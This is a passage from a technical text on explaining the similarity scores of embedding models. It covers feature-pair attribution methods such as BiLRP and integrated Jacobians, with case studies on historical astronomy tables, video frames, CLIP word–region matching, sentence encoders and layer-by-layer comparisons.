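Researchers have mostly used the test on classifiers, but Meijer and Bos ran it on their bee and fly. They shuffled the weights of VGG-16 and compared the new heatmaps with the original. The correlation never rose above 0.28 when they shuffled the layers cumulatively from the output down, but it ranged from 0.10 to 0.92 when they shuffled one layer at a time. They count the test as a success, but the 0.92 is hard to interpret without knowing how much the distance between the two images changed when they shuffled that layer. A similar heatmap is correct if the distance hardly changed, but if the distance changed a great deal, the heatmap failed to reflect it.

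For a table of feature pairs, it is best to randomise the entire encoder, confirm that the similarity score has changed, and recompute the table with several sets of random weights. The comparison with the original table should keep the signs and include the overlap between the strongest pairs. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied such tests to a weather model, and the heatmaps collapsed completely only after the layers nearest the input were randomised. The paper describes passing these tests as necessary but not sufficient.

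A reverse test changes the model's internals but not its behaviour. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes one that shifts the inputs and adjusts the model to compensate, so any change in the explanation is an error. A simpler version for embeddings is to rotate all of them in the same way. This leaves every dot product unchanged, so the contributions should stay the same too.

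### What the strongest pairs leave out

A faithful table can still mislead a reader who sees only part of it. Two long sentences have hundreds of token pairs and two images have thousands of patch pairs, so people usually plot only the strongest connections. The more the contributions are concentrated in a few pairs, the better such a plot represents the whole table.

Möller and colleagues examined this in a sentence model based on MPNet, using 1,000 test pairs from the STS Benchmark. They ranked the token pairs by the absolute size of their contributions and summed the contributions in that order. The strongest 5% summed to 77% of the score on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. For some sentence pairs, the strongest token pairs summed to far more than the score, and for others to less than zero. Getting the standard deviation below 5 points required 78% of all token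 pairs, and below 2 points required 92%. For two sentences of 20 tokens each, the top 5% is 20 token pairs and 78% is 312.

The sum varies so much because positive and negative contributions cancel. At layer 11 of this model, 38% of contributions were negative. Suppose a score of 0.6 includes three strong pairs that contribute 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. These add up to 1.2, so hundreds of weak pairs must together contribute −0.6. A plot of the three strong pairs would show only similarities and omit the many small differences that lowered the score.

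Plotting an attribution can remove more of it. For BiLRP's image plots, Eberle and colleagues first drop all contributions below a cutoff, which they chose mainly to limit computation. They then cap the largest contributions and raise the rest to a power, which fades the weaker connections further. They warn that this can hide similarity spread over many features. A uniform paper texture or a hospital's stain could influence a score through thousands of tiny contributions, while the plot shows a few lines between two cells.

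Anyone who publishes such a plot should therefore state the sum of the visible pairs' contributions and the separate totals of all positive and all negative contributions. Adding up contributions within words, phrases or regions before choosing what to show also helps, because it keeps the weak pairs in the total. A logo whose pixels together account for most of the score will then show up even if no single pair of pixels stands out.

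## Reading attributions on tables, pictures and sentences

A faithful attribution explains the similarity score of one pair, but a claim about the embedding, such as "this model matches pages by their borders", has to hold for many pairs, including ones nobody has looked at. How well the evidence supports such a claim depends on how the researcher chose the pairs and combined the results, and on what they expected to see.

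### Digits and borders in astronomical tables

Eberle and colleagues tried BiLRP on the Sphaera corpus, a collection of 358 astronomy textbooks from the 15th to the 17th century. The books contain thousands of numerical tables, and historians want to know which books share tables.

Deciding this takes an expert. In *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities*, Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2023) compare two tables of the Sun's declination, its angular distance from the celestial equator. Oronce Finé's 1532 table has one value per degree and fits on one page, while Christophorus Clavius's 1591 table has twelve values per degree and fills nine pages. For the same point, Finé has 0°23′22″ and Clavius has 0°24′. Rounding Finé's value would give 0°23′, so the two tables probably come from separate calculations of the same quantity. The collection has 9,793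 pages with numerical tables, which make about 48 million pairs, and none had a similarity rating.

Before building an embedding, Eberle and colleagues had to decide whether to compare tables by their numbers, printing style or layout. They chose numbers and designed a "bigram network", which measures how often each pair of neighbouring digits (a bigram) occurs on a page.

The first part of the network finds single digits. It was trained on a few hundred labelled digits and a similar number of image patches without digits. It produces ten maps of the page, one for each digit, with a small blob wherever that digit appears.

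The second part combines these maps using fixed rules. To find "25", it shifts the map for 5 to the left by about the width of a digit and keeps the smaller of the two values at each position:

$$a_{25} = \min\{a_2,\; \tau(a_5)\}$$

Here $a_2$ and $a_5$ are the two maps and $\tau$ is the shift. If the 2 has an activation of 0.9 and the 5 beside it has 0.8, the result is 0.8. If no 5 follows the 2, the result is 0. Since printers spaced their digits differently, the network tries shifts of 8, 10 and 12 pixels and keeps the largest result. It then sums each bigram's map over the whole page, and the 100 sums, one for each bigram from 00 to 99, form the embedding. The similarity score of two pages is the dot product of their embeddings.

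This design needs labels for digits but not for pairs of tables. It can detect bigrams that never occurred in training. If the training pages contained only "12" and "51", the network could still find "25".

To check the bigram network, Eberle and colleagues took two tables they had already confirmed were similar and used BiLRP to explain the network's similarity score. They did the same for an embedding from layer 17 of VGG-16. In the bigram network, the contributions connected identical digit pairs, even in different places on the two pages. VGG-16 did not distinguish between different digit pairs, and part of its score came from the table borders. In a similar comparison in the 2023 study, VGG-16 correctly matched the tables with a score about as high as the bigram network's, but most of that score came from borders and other geometric shapes.

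The network adds up each bigram over the page, so the plot connects every "25" on one page with every "25" on the other. Three occurrences on one page and two on the other give six connections, most of them between unrelated rows. The plot therefore confirms that the network compares digits, but not that the two tables have the same numbers in the same order.

### Whether one pair is enough

Eberle and colleagues stress that a single pair of tables was enough to show that the bigram network suited this task better than VGG-16. This is only partly convincing. One pair can disprove the claim that VGG-16 compares tables only by their digits, but it can't show how often VGG-16 relies on borders, or that the bigram network never does.

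One good result rules out little. If a fault affects a share $p$ of all pairs, a random sample of $n$ pairs will miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. A single pair has a 10% chance of missing a fault that affects 90% of pairs, and it takes 29 pairs to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 10% of pairs. These figures assume that the attribution always reveals the fault and that the pairs are random, but Eberle and colleagues chose theirs because the tables were similar.

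The design of the bigram network is a better reason to trust it. Only the 100 bigram totals affect the score, so a border can change the score only if the network wrongly detects digits in the border. In the 2023 study, when the digit detector was trained without the patches of text and drawings, almost 60% of its activation on fully annotated table pages fell outside the digits, compared with 9% when it was trained with them. A test on single digits would have missed this fault, because the detector still recognised 95 to 96% of them without the patches, about the same as with them.

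The attribution for a pair of similar tables also can't reveal a false match. Suppose two tables contain the same bigrams in a different order. The bigram network would give them identical embeddings, and the attribution would look perfect, with every digit pair connected to an identical one.

### How the later study validated its embedding

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the whole collection in *Historical insights at scale*. They used an improved network and checked it at three levels rather than relying on one pair.

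The new network also counts isolated digits, which brings the embedding to 110 numbers. It counts separate detections instead of adding up activation, because a total activation of 100 could come from two clear bigrams or four faint ones.

The researchers first tested the detector on single digits, where it reached 96% accuracy after training on about 2,500 annotated numbers. They then marked every digit on 11 varied pages and compared the true bigram counts with the network's. The average correlation ranged from 0.84 on pages with few digits to 0.93 on the densest pages, where a text recognition program trained on Latin books reached only 0.49.

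The third check came closest to the historians' task. An expert had identified pages with Sun-Zodiac tables, which list the Sun's position in the zodiac for each day of the year. The researchers split 71 of these pages into two halves, gave each page in one half the label of its nearest neighbour in the other, and measured the purity of the resulting groups.

| Embedding | Purity |
|---|---|
| Counts of detected bigrams | 90% |
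| Total activation of each bigram | 81% |
| Counts of single digits | 78% |
| VGG-16 | 64% |

This agrees with the earlier attributions for VGG-16, although the embedding here came from the end of the last convolutional block instead of layer 17. Sun-Zodiac tables are a hard test because they contain only the numbers 1 to 31, so their bigram counts are similar. But the test covers just one kind of table, so the 90% may not apply to the rest of the collection.

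None of these checks needed similarity ratings. Marking digits and recognising a known table are much easier than rating how similar two pages are. The 2023 study repeats the claim that a single pair was enough to verify the network, but its results from hundreds of labelled digits and dozens of labelled pages are stronger evidence.

The Sun-Zodiac tables also show that whether a match is false can depend on what a historian is looking for. One version gives the Sun's positions for the 16th century and another gives them for antiquity. Both contain essentially the same numbers, but the column of positions is shifted by a fixed number of days. The network's similarity score does not distinguish them. This suits a historian looking for every Sun-Zodiac table, but it is a problem for one tracing the ancient version, which Eberle and colleagues found originated in Wittenberg. The shift was easy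 to see when they plotted only the contributions of the bigram "30".

### Static objects in sports videos

It is usually easier to say which features ought to match in photographs. Eberle and colleagues explained the similarity of several pairs of photographs using layer 31 of VGG-16, the last layer before its classifier. For two pictures of birds, the eyes contributed to the score, as one might expect. In another pair, the model matched a horse's muzzle with a sheep's head. In a third, the similarity came from a small white calf on the right of one picture, not from the two large animals that seemed the obvious match.

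They then used BiLRP to examine a statistic instead of a single score. A good image embedding should change little when an object moves or turns, a property called invariance. But an embedding that gave every picture the same vector would also pass that test, so the measure has to compare related pictures with unrelated ones:

$$\text{Inv} = \frac{\text{average similarity of nearby frames in a video}}{\text{average similarity of all pairs of frames}}$$

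Nearby frames were at most five frames apart, and the second average included frames from different videos. Nobody had to rate any pictures, because frames a fraction of a second apart nearly always show the same scene. In a collection of sports videos, the ratio rose with depth in VGG-16, from 2.30 at layer 5 through 2.31, 2.43 and 2.87 to 4.00 at layer 31.

To test whether the deeper layers had learned to recognise an athlete in any position, as this suggests, Eberle and colleagues split the numerator into contributions from pairs of frames and applied BiLRP to some of these pairs. For a diver turning in the air, the similarity did come from the parts of the rotating body. For a footballer taking a corner kick, some came from the moving player, but a sizeable part came from the corner flag, which stayed still. For a golfer, part of it came from a small red object in the grass that a viewer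 could easily overlook.

Anything that stays the same within a video but differs between videos raises this ratio, whether or not the embedding handles movement well. If static objects accounted for 40% of the similarity between nearby frames and almost none of the average over all pairs, removing their contribution would lower a ratio of 4.00 to about 2.4. The true share is unknown because the researchers looked at only a few pairs. The rise with depth could still be partly genuine, because static objects may also raise the ratio in the early layers.

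The same problem appeared in illustrations from the astronomy books. VGG-16 gave high similarity scores to two pairs in which one picture was a rotated version of the other. These scores came mainly from fixed elements at the centre of one pair and at the border of the other, not from the parts that had rotated.

Eberle and colleagues suggest building a better measure from the attributions, perhaps together with optical flow, which estimates how each part of a picture moves between frames. One could then count only the similarity between matching parts that had moved. Calculating this at all five layers would show how much of the rise is due to real invariance.

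### Matching words with regions of a picture

For CLIP, each feature pair can consist of a word and an image patch, so researchers can check whether the similarity attributed to the word "dog" comes from the patches that show the dog. Möller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) did this for thousands of captioned photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. They used integrated Jacobians and kept only objects that appeared once in the picture. Their paper, *Explaining Vision-Language Similarities in Dual Encoders with Feature-Pair Attributions*, is an early version of the CLIP paper by Moeller and colleagues.

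For each object named in a caption, let $A_p$ be the total contribution of that word with patch $p$. The researchers measured how much of the word's positive contribution came from inside the object's box:

$$\text{in-box share} = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{box}} \max(0, A_p)}{\sum_{p} \max(0, A_p)}$$

The tests covered OpenAI's original CLIP models and several others given the same kind of training on different collections of pictures. The table gives the percentage of about 3,500 COCO cases in which more than half of the positive contribution fell inside the box. All the models in the table use image encoders of the same size.

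| Model or its training data | Original model | After training on COCO captions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 72.3% | 78.0% |
| LAION | 49.4% | 71.1% |
| DFN | 46.5% | 71.4% |
| MetaCLIP | 44.2% | 57.5% |
| CommonPool | 43.0% | 57.7% |
| DataComp | 38.5% | 72.4% |

The further training used only whole pictures and their captions, without the boxes. Contrastive training can therefore teach an encoder to connect words with regions, even though its objective rewards only the overall match between picture and caption. OpenAI's model did well from the start, possibly because its undisclosed training data already included COCO, as Möller and colleagues suspect.

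The average in-box share differed widely between objects. In the DFN model, it was 0.92 for sheep and 0.07 for snowboards. Shares were also low for phones and baseball bats. Part of this gap may be due to box size. If a word's contribution were spread evenly over the picture, a box that covered 5% of it would get a share of 0.05, and a box that covered 60% would get 0.60. Dividing the in-box share by the share of the picture that the box covers would make the comparison fairer. The improvement from further training doesn't have this problem, because the boxes were the same before and after.

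A low share can have several causes. In a picture of a dog in a yellow truck, the model connected "dog" with something unidentifiable in the background, which was clearly a mistake. For a sink in a bathroom, the contribution was spread over the surroundings, so the share was only 0.17. Bathrooms and sinks usually appear together, so the surroundings help the model match the picture to a caption about a sink, but they would do the same in a bathroom without one. In other cases, the contribution extended past the edge of the box. Some of this is likely to happen because the researchers attributed the score to a deep layer, where each patch contains information from its surroundings.

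Negative contributions are also easy to misread. One test used photographs with two different objects that the caption also named, such as a giraffe and a zebra. The contribution between a word and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the contribution between the word and the other object was negative in 65.6%. So a blue patch over the zebra may only mean that the zebra doesn't match the word "giraffe". It doesn't show that the model found no match for the zebra elsewhere in the caption.

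Finally, the researchers replaced an object in the caption with a plausible wrong one and measured how the contribution between the object word and the original object's box changed. The contribution fell in 95.2% of 100 hand-written COCO examples, but in only 74.0% of captions from an automatic procedure. It turned negative when "a slice of pizza on a plate" became "a coffee in a mug", but only fell to a lower, still clearly positive value when "teddy bear" became "book". Because the test compares two attributions that differ by a single known change, it requires neither similarity ratings nor a perfect attribution method, though it does require the object's location.

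### Pooling sentences by part of speech

Reading token pairs one sentence at a time gives plenty of examples but no overview. Vasileiou and Eberle therefore pooled BiLRP's contributions over all 1,379 test pairs of the STS Benchmark. They used a program to tag each word as a noun, a verb or another part of speech, and then added up the contributions for every combination of tags. For tags $P$ and $Q$, the total is

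$$R_{PQ} = \sum_{(x,x')}\;\sum_{i \in P,\; i' \in Q} R_{ii'}$$

The first sum covers the sentence pairs, and the second covers the tokens with those tags in each pair. Dividing all the totals by the largest absolute total then put the results for different encoders on the same scale.

They compared three encoders. The first used BERT's vector for a special token at the start of the sentence as the embedding. The second averaged all of BERT's token vectors. The third averaged the token vectors of SBERT, the encoder trained for similarity.

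In the averaged BERT, the largest total came from the pair of separator tokens, special markers that BERT's tokenizer adds to the end of every sentence. Pairs of nouns came second, and nouns with verbs third, even though two sentences have only one pair of final separators and often several pairs of nouns. In SBERT, the separator pair mattered much less, although a noun paired with a separator was still among the strongest combinations. SBERT relied most on pairs of nouns and also gave considerable weight to verbs with verbs and nouns with adjectives.

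A separator has no meaning, so its contribution can't reflect what the sentences are about. It may still be fairly harmless. If it adds about the same amount to every score, it raises the baseline but leaves the order of the pairs unchanged. Separators contributed more in the averaged BERT than in the version with the start token, yet the averaged BERT ordered the STS pairs more like people did. Its rank correlation was 47.3, compared with 20.3 for the start-token version and 84.7 for SBERT. A large contribution from an irrelevant feature is a reason to investigate, but not proof that the feature causes errors.

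Adding up contributions favours common combinations. If 1,000 pairs of nouns contribute 0.01 each, they total 10, while 10 pairs of interjections contributing 0.2 each total only 2, even though each interjection pair has 20 times as much influence. When Vasileiou and Eberle used the average contribution instead of the sum, "yes" with "yes" and "no" with "no" stood out in SBERT, and the separators became even more prominent in BERT. It is worth computing both, because the sum shows which combinations matter most across a collection, while the average shows which could matter a great deal in a single sentence.

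Pooling by part of speech also hides which words matched, since "tumor" with "tumor" and "tumor" with "bicycle" both count as noun pairs. The individual attributions showed that in encoders without special training for similarity, strong contributions often came from identical tokens. A multilingual version of BERT also matched "two" with "three" and "train" with "waiting", which are related words but poor evidence that two sentences mean the same thing.

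The most useful comparison may be the one Vasileiou and Eberle made for multilingual BERT, between pooled results for pairs of English sentences and for pairs with one sentence in English and one in German. Noun-noun and verb-verb interactions contributed less to similarity in the mixed pairs. German pairs relied heavily on determiners, such as "eine" with "eine". Rank correlations with human ratings were also much lower for mixed pairs, at about 25 to 36 across several language combinations, compared with 47 to 59 within one language. Someone without ratings could get similar evidence by checking how often a sentence's nearest neighbour in the other language is its translation.

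### Repeated words in biomedical sentences

Vasileiou and Eberle's study of biomedical text shows how ratings and attributions can support different parts of a conclusion. They tested SBERT, the averaged BERT and SGPT on BIOSSES, a set of 100 sentence pairs that five experts had rated for similarity.

All three encoders agreed well with the experts on very similar sentence pairs but poorly on dissimilar ones. The researchers then took the quarters of sentence pairs with the highest and lowest predicted similarity and listed the five strongest token pairs for each encoder.

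| Encoder | Among the strongest when predicted similarity was high | Among the strongest when it was low |
|---|---|---|
| SBERT | leukemia–leukemia, cancer–cancer | tumors–tumors, nucleotides–rna |
| BERT | tumor–tumor, cancers–cancers | mutant–mutations, mutations–found |
| SGPT | miR-126–reports, regulated–of | KRAS–driven, oxidative–downward |

SBERT and BERT mostly matched identical or closely related words. Vasileiou and Eberle conclude that this matching works when sentences are similar, because similar sentences tend to share their main terms. It fails when two sentences about the same disease say different things, since recognising the difference may require understanding a negation, for example.

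The researchers formed both groups from the encoders' own scores, so the lists of token pairs did not depend on the experts' ratings, and anyone could produce such lists for unrated sentences. But without the ratings, the researchers would not have known that the encoders were less accurate on dissimilar sentences, and so could not have concluded that matching words fails there. The list for SBERT would have shown only that "leukemia" matched "leukemia", a match that a good encoder might also make.

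Even with ratings, the link between matching words and the errors remains a plausible guess. The group with low predicted similarity would not contain the worst false matches, because those would have a high predicted similarity. Comparing the token pairs in false matches with those in correct matches would have been a more direct test. The errors may also partly reflect a high baseline cosine rather than a wrong ordering of the pairs.

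The interpretation of SGPT is even weaker. Vasileiou and Eberle suggest that it is better at matching specialised terms, such as the names of the gene-regulating molecules miR-126 and miR-223. But its strongest token pairs connect these names with words like "reports", or "regulated" with "of". Each group had only about 25 sentence pairs, so one unusual sentence could put a token pair among the strongest. SGPT had the highest correlation with the experts, but its 69.6 was only slightly above SBERT's 66.7.

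### From a pattern to a testable prediction

People can find a reason for almost any match once they have seen it, so it helps to write down beforehand which features should match. For the astronomical tables, identical digit pairs should contribute and borders should not. For the footballer, the player should contribute more than the flag. The list should also include features that might be acceptable, such as the bathroom around a sink, with a note on which uses would make them a problem.

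The next step is to read individual pairs. In a random sample of about 30 high-scoring pairs, a common fault will probably appear. Pairs that a reference model or a record of origin has marked as suspicious should go in a separate group, because they were chosen for looking wrong and would make the fault seem more common than it is. Some pairs with ordinary scores are useful for comparison. If separators contribute just as much to those scores, they can't be the reason the other pairs scored high.

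Pooling then shows whether a pattern extends beyond the examples that suggested it. A simple measure is the share of each pair's positive contributions that comes from the expected feature pairs, similar to the in-box share for CLIP. The spread matters as well as the average, because an average share of 0.5 could mean that every pair gets half its positive contributions from the expected feature pairs, or that half the pairs rely entirely on irrelevant ones.

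The result is still only a suspicion about what causes the similarity. To make it testable, one should name a change to the input, predict its effect on the score, and say what result would count against the suspicion. The cases above could lead to predictions like these:

| Suspicion | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 matches tables by their borders | Erasing the borders lowers the score of two similar tables more than erasing as many pixels of digits | Erasing digits lowers the score at least as much |
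| The corner flag makes nearby frames similar | Covering the flag in one frame lowers the score more than covering an equal area of grass | Both changes have about the same effect |
| Separators raise all of BERT's scores | Removing them lowers the scores of related and unrelated sentences by similar amounts | The scores hardly change, or the order of the pairs changes a lot |
| SBERT relies on repeated medical terms | Replacing a shared term with a synonym in one sentence lowers the score clearly | The score falls no more than after other rewording that keeps the meaning |

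The test should use new pairs. The pairs that led to the suspicion stood out because the pattern was unusually strong in them, so reusing them would exaggerate the effect.

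## Comparing the layers of the model

Any layer of an encoder can supply the embedding, so comparing a pair's similarity score across layers can show roughly where in the network a fault arises and whether an earlier layer would suit the task better. This comparison isn't possible with a model that returns only its final embedding.

### Faces and illustrations in VGG-16

Eberle and colleagues used BiLRP to judge how well different layers of VGG-16, trained to classify ordinary photographs, would work on other kinds of pictures. They used two collections of faces, Unconstrained Facial Images (UFI) and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), as well as the illustrations from the early astronomy books. From each collection they took a test picture and the training picture most similar to it, and explained the similarity at layers 17 and 31.

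At layer 31, the similarity of two faces came mainly from the eyes or nose, and that of two illustrations came from a few lines. At layer 17, much more of each picture contributed. Eberle and colleagues suspected that the top layers had discarded too much of each picture to match it accurately, even if they could still distinguish fine differences around the eyes.

To check this, they trained linear classifiers on the activations of five layers. The classifiers had to identify the person in a photograph or the class of an illustration. Their accuracies on new pictures were:

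| Collection | Classes | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 17 | Layer 24 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFI (faces) | 605 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| LFW (faces) | 61 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Astronomical illustrations | 111 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Layer 17 was best for all three collections, as the attributions had suggested. But the attributions gave little idea of how much the choice of layer would matter. Between layers 17 and 31, accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.19 on UFI, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 on the illustrations.

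Eberle and colleagues attribute the drop to the top layers being specialised for the original task. The small size of the pictures may also have contributed. VGG-16 halves the width and height of its grid five times, so a face of 64 × 64 pixels is reduced to an 8 × 8 grid at layer 17 and a 2 × 2 grid at layer 31. Repeating the test with larger pictures would help separate the two explanations.

The confirmation needed class labels, such as the names of the people in the photographs. Nobody had to rate how similar two faces were, but without the names the attributions would have supported only a guess. A measure that uses no labels can also be misleading. The invariance ratio from the sports videos was highest at layer 31, which was the worst of the five layers for recognising faces.

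These classifiers, like the hospital classifiers in pathology, test the similarity score only indirectly. One could use the same labels to check how often a picture's nearest neighbour shows the same person, which is closer to what a search engine does.

### Later layers and unfamiliar pictures

Newer image encoders show a similar pattern. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on every layer of a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. After they fine-tuned the model on a dataset, its last layers worked best on that dataset. Without fine-tuning, the last layers did worse the more the dataset seemed to differ from the model's original training images. They couldn't measure this difference directly, so they ranked the datasets by the fine-tuned model's accuracy, which is a rough substitute because a dataset can be difficult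 for other reasons.

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, extended the comparison to 15 image encoders and 18 datasets, and also tested the outputs of eight operations within each layer. Among models with 307 million parameters, using the best location instead of the usual final output raised accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points for DINOv3 and 4.4 for the older ViT. These figures are upper limits because the researchers used the test results to choose the best location.

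The improvement was larger on datasets that were harder for the encoders, with a rank correlation of 0.87. This is partly because easy datasets leave little room for improvement. DINOv3's final output, for example, already classified 99.7% of one set of flower photographs correctly. Better evidence comes from a controlled test in which the researchers trained classifiers on clean pictures and tested them on copies with added noise, blur, snow or changed contrast. As the damage became more severe, the improvement grew and the best layer moved earlier in the network.

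Contrastive training doesn't guarantee that the output layer gives the best embedding either. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that a model trained to match images with text had its strongest general-purpose embeddings in intermediate layers. It therefore makes sense to check those layers too, even in a recent encoder, when examining it on scanned tables, X-rays or other images that may be rare in its training data.

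### Wording and meaning in language models

For text, people often assume that early layers represent the wording and later layers the meaning. Rizwan and colleagues tested this at every layer with the triplets described earlier, each made up of an anchor sentence $a$, its paraphrase $p$ and a similarly worded distractor $d$. They scaled each layer's sentence embeddings to length 1 and measured the distances $D_\ell$ between them at layer $\ell$. The success rate is the share of the $N$ triplets in which the anchor and the paraphrase form the closest pair:

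$$SR_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(a,p,d)} \mathbb{1}\big[\,D_\ell(a,p) < \min\{D_\ell(a,d),\, D_\ell(p,d)\}\,\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so a smaller distance means a higher cosine. If the anchor has a cosine of 0.88 with the paraphrase and 0.95 with the distractor, the distances are 0.49 and 0.32, and the triplet counts as a failure even though the paraphrase's cosine is also high. If the three distances were in random order, the success rate would be one third. Because the formula only compares distances within a layer, it can be used on layers with very different baseline cosines.

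The study used two collections of triplets. CounterFact provided 125,000 that mostly change a name, such as "Justin Fleming was originally from", "Justin Fleming was native to" and "Andrew Durante is originally from". SugarCrepe++ provided 4,752 made of picture captions that change an object, an attribute or a relation, for example from open pizza boxes to closed ones.

Rizwan and colleagues tested pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of two language model families, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. They also tested two models trained to produce embeddings, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B. For each model, they tried both the average of the token vectors and the last token's vector as the sentence embedding.

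In the general-purpose language models, shared wording caused errors at every depth. With averaged tokens, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers and recovered later. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions behaved almost identically up to about the middle layers, but the instruction-tuned versions improved faster after that. Instruction tuning therefore seems to change mainly the later layers. Even in those layers, errors remained common on SugarCrepe++.

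The two embedding models handled changed names almost perfectly but did poorly on changed attributes and relations. Contrastive training could produce this pattern. The other items in a batch usually concern entirely different things, so an encoder can achieve a low loss without learning to separate "inside" from "outside".

These triplets are similarity labels, because whoever wrote each one decided that the paraphrase should be closer than the distractor. This is much easier than rating each pair of captions on a scale, and a language model can write thousands of triplets for someone to spot-check. However, the results only apply to the kinds of change in the triplets, so perfect success on changed names would not have been evidence about the pizza boxes.

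Rizwan and colleagues also showed that a carefully chosen layer can still have this fault. BERTScore, a popular measure of summary quality, compares token vectors from one layer of an encoder. For the model they tested, the default is layer 40, which agreed well with human judgements in a translation benchmark. The researchers had a language model write a text for each of 500 documents that reused the document's words but conveyed none of its content. This text scored at least as high as the real summary in 64% of cases.

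### Conflicting evidence about the middle layers

To measure how much of the wording each layer retains, Rizwan and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations while the model itself stays unchanged. Each probe received a token's vector $h$ from one layer and had to identify the token. It computed

$$z = W_\ell\, h + b_\ell$$

and chose the vocabulary token whose input embedding had the highest cosine with $z$. The table $W_\ell$ started out leaving $h$ unchanged, and training included a weak penalty for moving away from that. High accuracy therefore means that a simple adjustment is enough to recover the word.

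The probes were very accurate in the earliest layers and least accurate around the middle. Their accuracy partly recovered in later layers and fell again near the output. The researchers then tested each layer's sentence embeddings on MTEB, a large set of embedding benchmarks. Scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity also dipped or stagnated in the middle, and usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the final one. Clustering and reranking scores showed no such dip. Both word identity and meaning therefore seemed hard to recover between about 40% and 60% of the way through the network.

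Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. On 32 MTEB tasks, the layers between 25% and 75% of their language models' depth outperformed the early and late layers by 10 to 20%.

Averaging the token vectors may be one reason for the disagreement. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the vector of the first token, usually a special start marker, becomes a thousand or more times longer in the middle layers of many language models. An average over all tokens is then almost entirely that one vector. Suppose two sentences share a first vector of length 1,000, and the sum of each sentence's other vectors has length 10. Even if those sums are perpendicular to each other and to the first vector, the cosine is 1,000,000/1,000,100, or 0.9999. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large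 Language Models* (2026) reports that almost any two words, including random pairs, had a cosine near 1.000 until the researchers excluded the first token.

If every sentence begins with the same start marker, the order of the pairs can still be right, although low-precision arithmetic may round away the small differences. An ordinary first word could do more damage. In most language models, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the first vector depends only on the first word. "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes" would then match its distractor, which also starts with "People", better than its paraphrase, which starts with "Individuals".

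This may have affected the averaged embeddings in Rizwan and colleagues' study. Their formula includes every token, and *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found very large activations in Gemma 3 even without a start marker. But averaging can't explain the dip in the token-identity probes, which used one token at a time. Scores on a word-sense test in Gemma 3, which also used single tokens, dipped in the middle layers too.

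Odonnat and colleagues' larger study fits the view that middle layers can be useful if the vectors are prepared properly. For language models, the best fixed location was a normalisation step at 60% depth, which recovered an average of 86% of the possible gain over the final output. The researchers left out special tokens before averaging, and normalisation keeps any one token's vector from being far longer than the rest. They trained classifiers and did not compare cosines, so whether the middle layers are good for similarity search remains open.

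### Information that is present but not used

A probe can show that a layer contains information, but not that the model uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example. A network receives three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and its hidden layer computes $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output is the second of these values. A probe can read $i+j$ perfectly from the first value and $k$ from the third, but changing either value would not affect the output.

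*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found a similar result in trained networks. Probes recovered properties such as a verb's tense and the grammatical number of a sentence's subject about equally well whether or not the network had needed them for its task.

Conversely, a property can influence a similarity score even if a probe has trouble finding it. In Rizwan and colleagues' study, shared words caused the most errors in the layers where words were hardest to identify. If a layer re-encodes every word in a complicated but consistent way, two sentences with the same words will still get similar vectors, although a linear probe can no longer tell which words they contain. Rizwan and colleagues accept that their probes do not establish a cause. Establishing one requires changing the wording or the activations and measuring the effect on the score.

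### Attributing one score to different layers

Computing the similarity at another layer gives a different score. The layer for attribution can be chosen separately, by keeping the final score and dividing it among the token vectors of any earlier layer. The total is the same for every layer apart from approximation error, but the individual contributions can differ greatly between layers.

Möller and colleagues applied integrated Jacobians to their MPNet sentence model and found that 38% of the contributions were negative at layer 11, whereas 95% were positive at the output. In one example, the word "poorly" reversed the meaning of a sentence. It made a negative contribution at layers 7 and 11, but this was absent at the output. Someone who looked only at the output would have concluded that the model ignored the word.

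A likely reason is that each token vector at the output already includes information from the rest of its sentence. Suppose two sentences have four words each, and each of the 16 word pairs contributes 0.05 to the similarity score, for a total of 0.80. Replacing "well" with "poorly" might shift every vector in its sentence a little, so that each pair contributes 0.03 and the score falls to 0.48. The effect is large, but no contribution is negative. At an earlier layer, the same effect could appear as a few negative contributions from "poorly" itself.

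Taking dot products between the last layer's token vectors is quick, but it can make an encoder appear to ignore negation when it does not. The best layer to use also varies between models. In one model based on RoBERTa, contributions were mostly positive in the output layer and in the layers just before it. It therefore makes sense to start near the output and move back a few layers at a time, stopping when the contributions no longer add up closely enough to the score.

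### A procedure for choosing layers

The method for turning each layer's token vectors into an embedding should be chosen before comparing layers, because it affects which layer looks best. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) compared the layers of 25 text models on 13 datasets. When they averaged the token vectors, an early layer was best in 61.1% of runs. When they used the vector of a special token at the start of the text, a late layer was best in 66.8%. The final layer's embedding should be computed exactly as it is in the application. Embeddings from the other layers should leave out padding and special tokens, and in language models the first token too. If random pairs of embeddings still have an average cosine close to 1, a single token or coordinate probably dominates.

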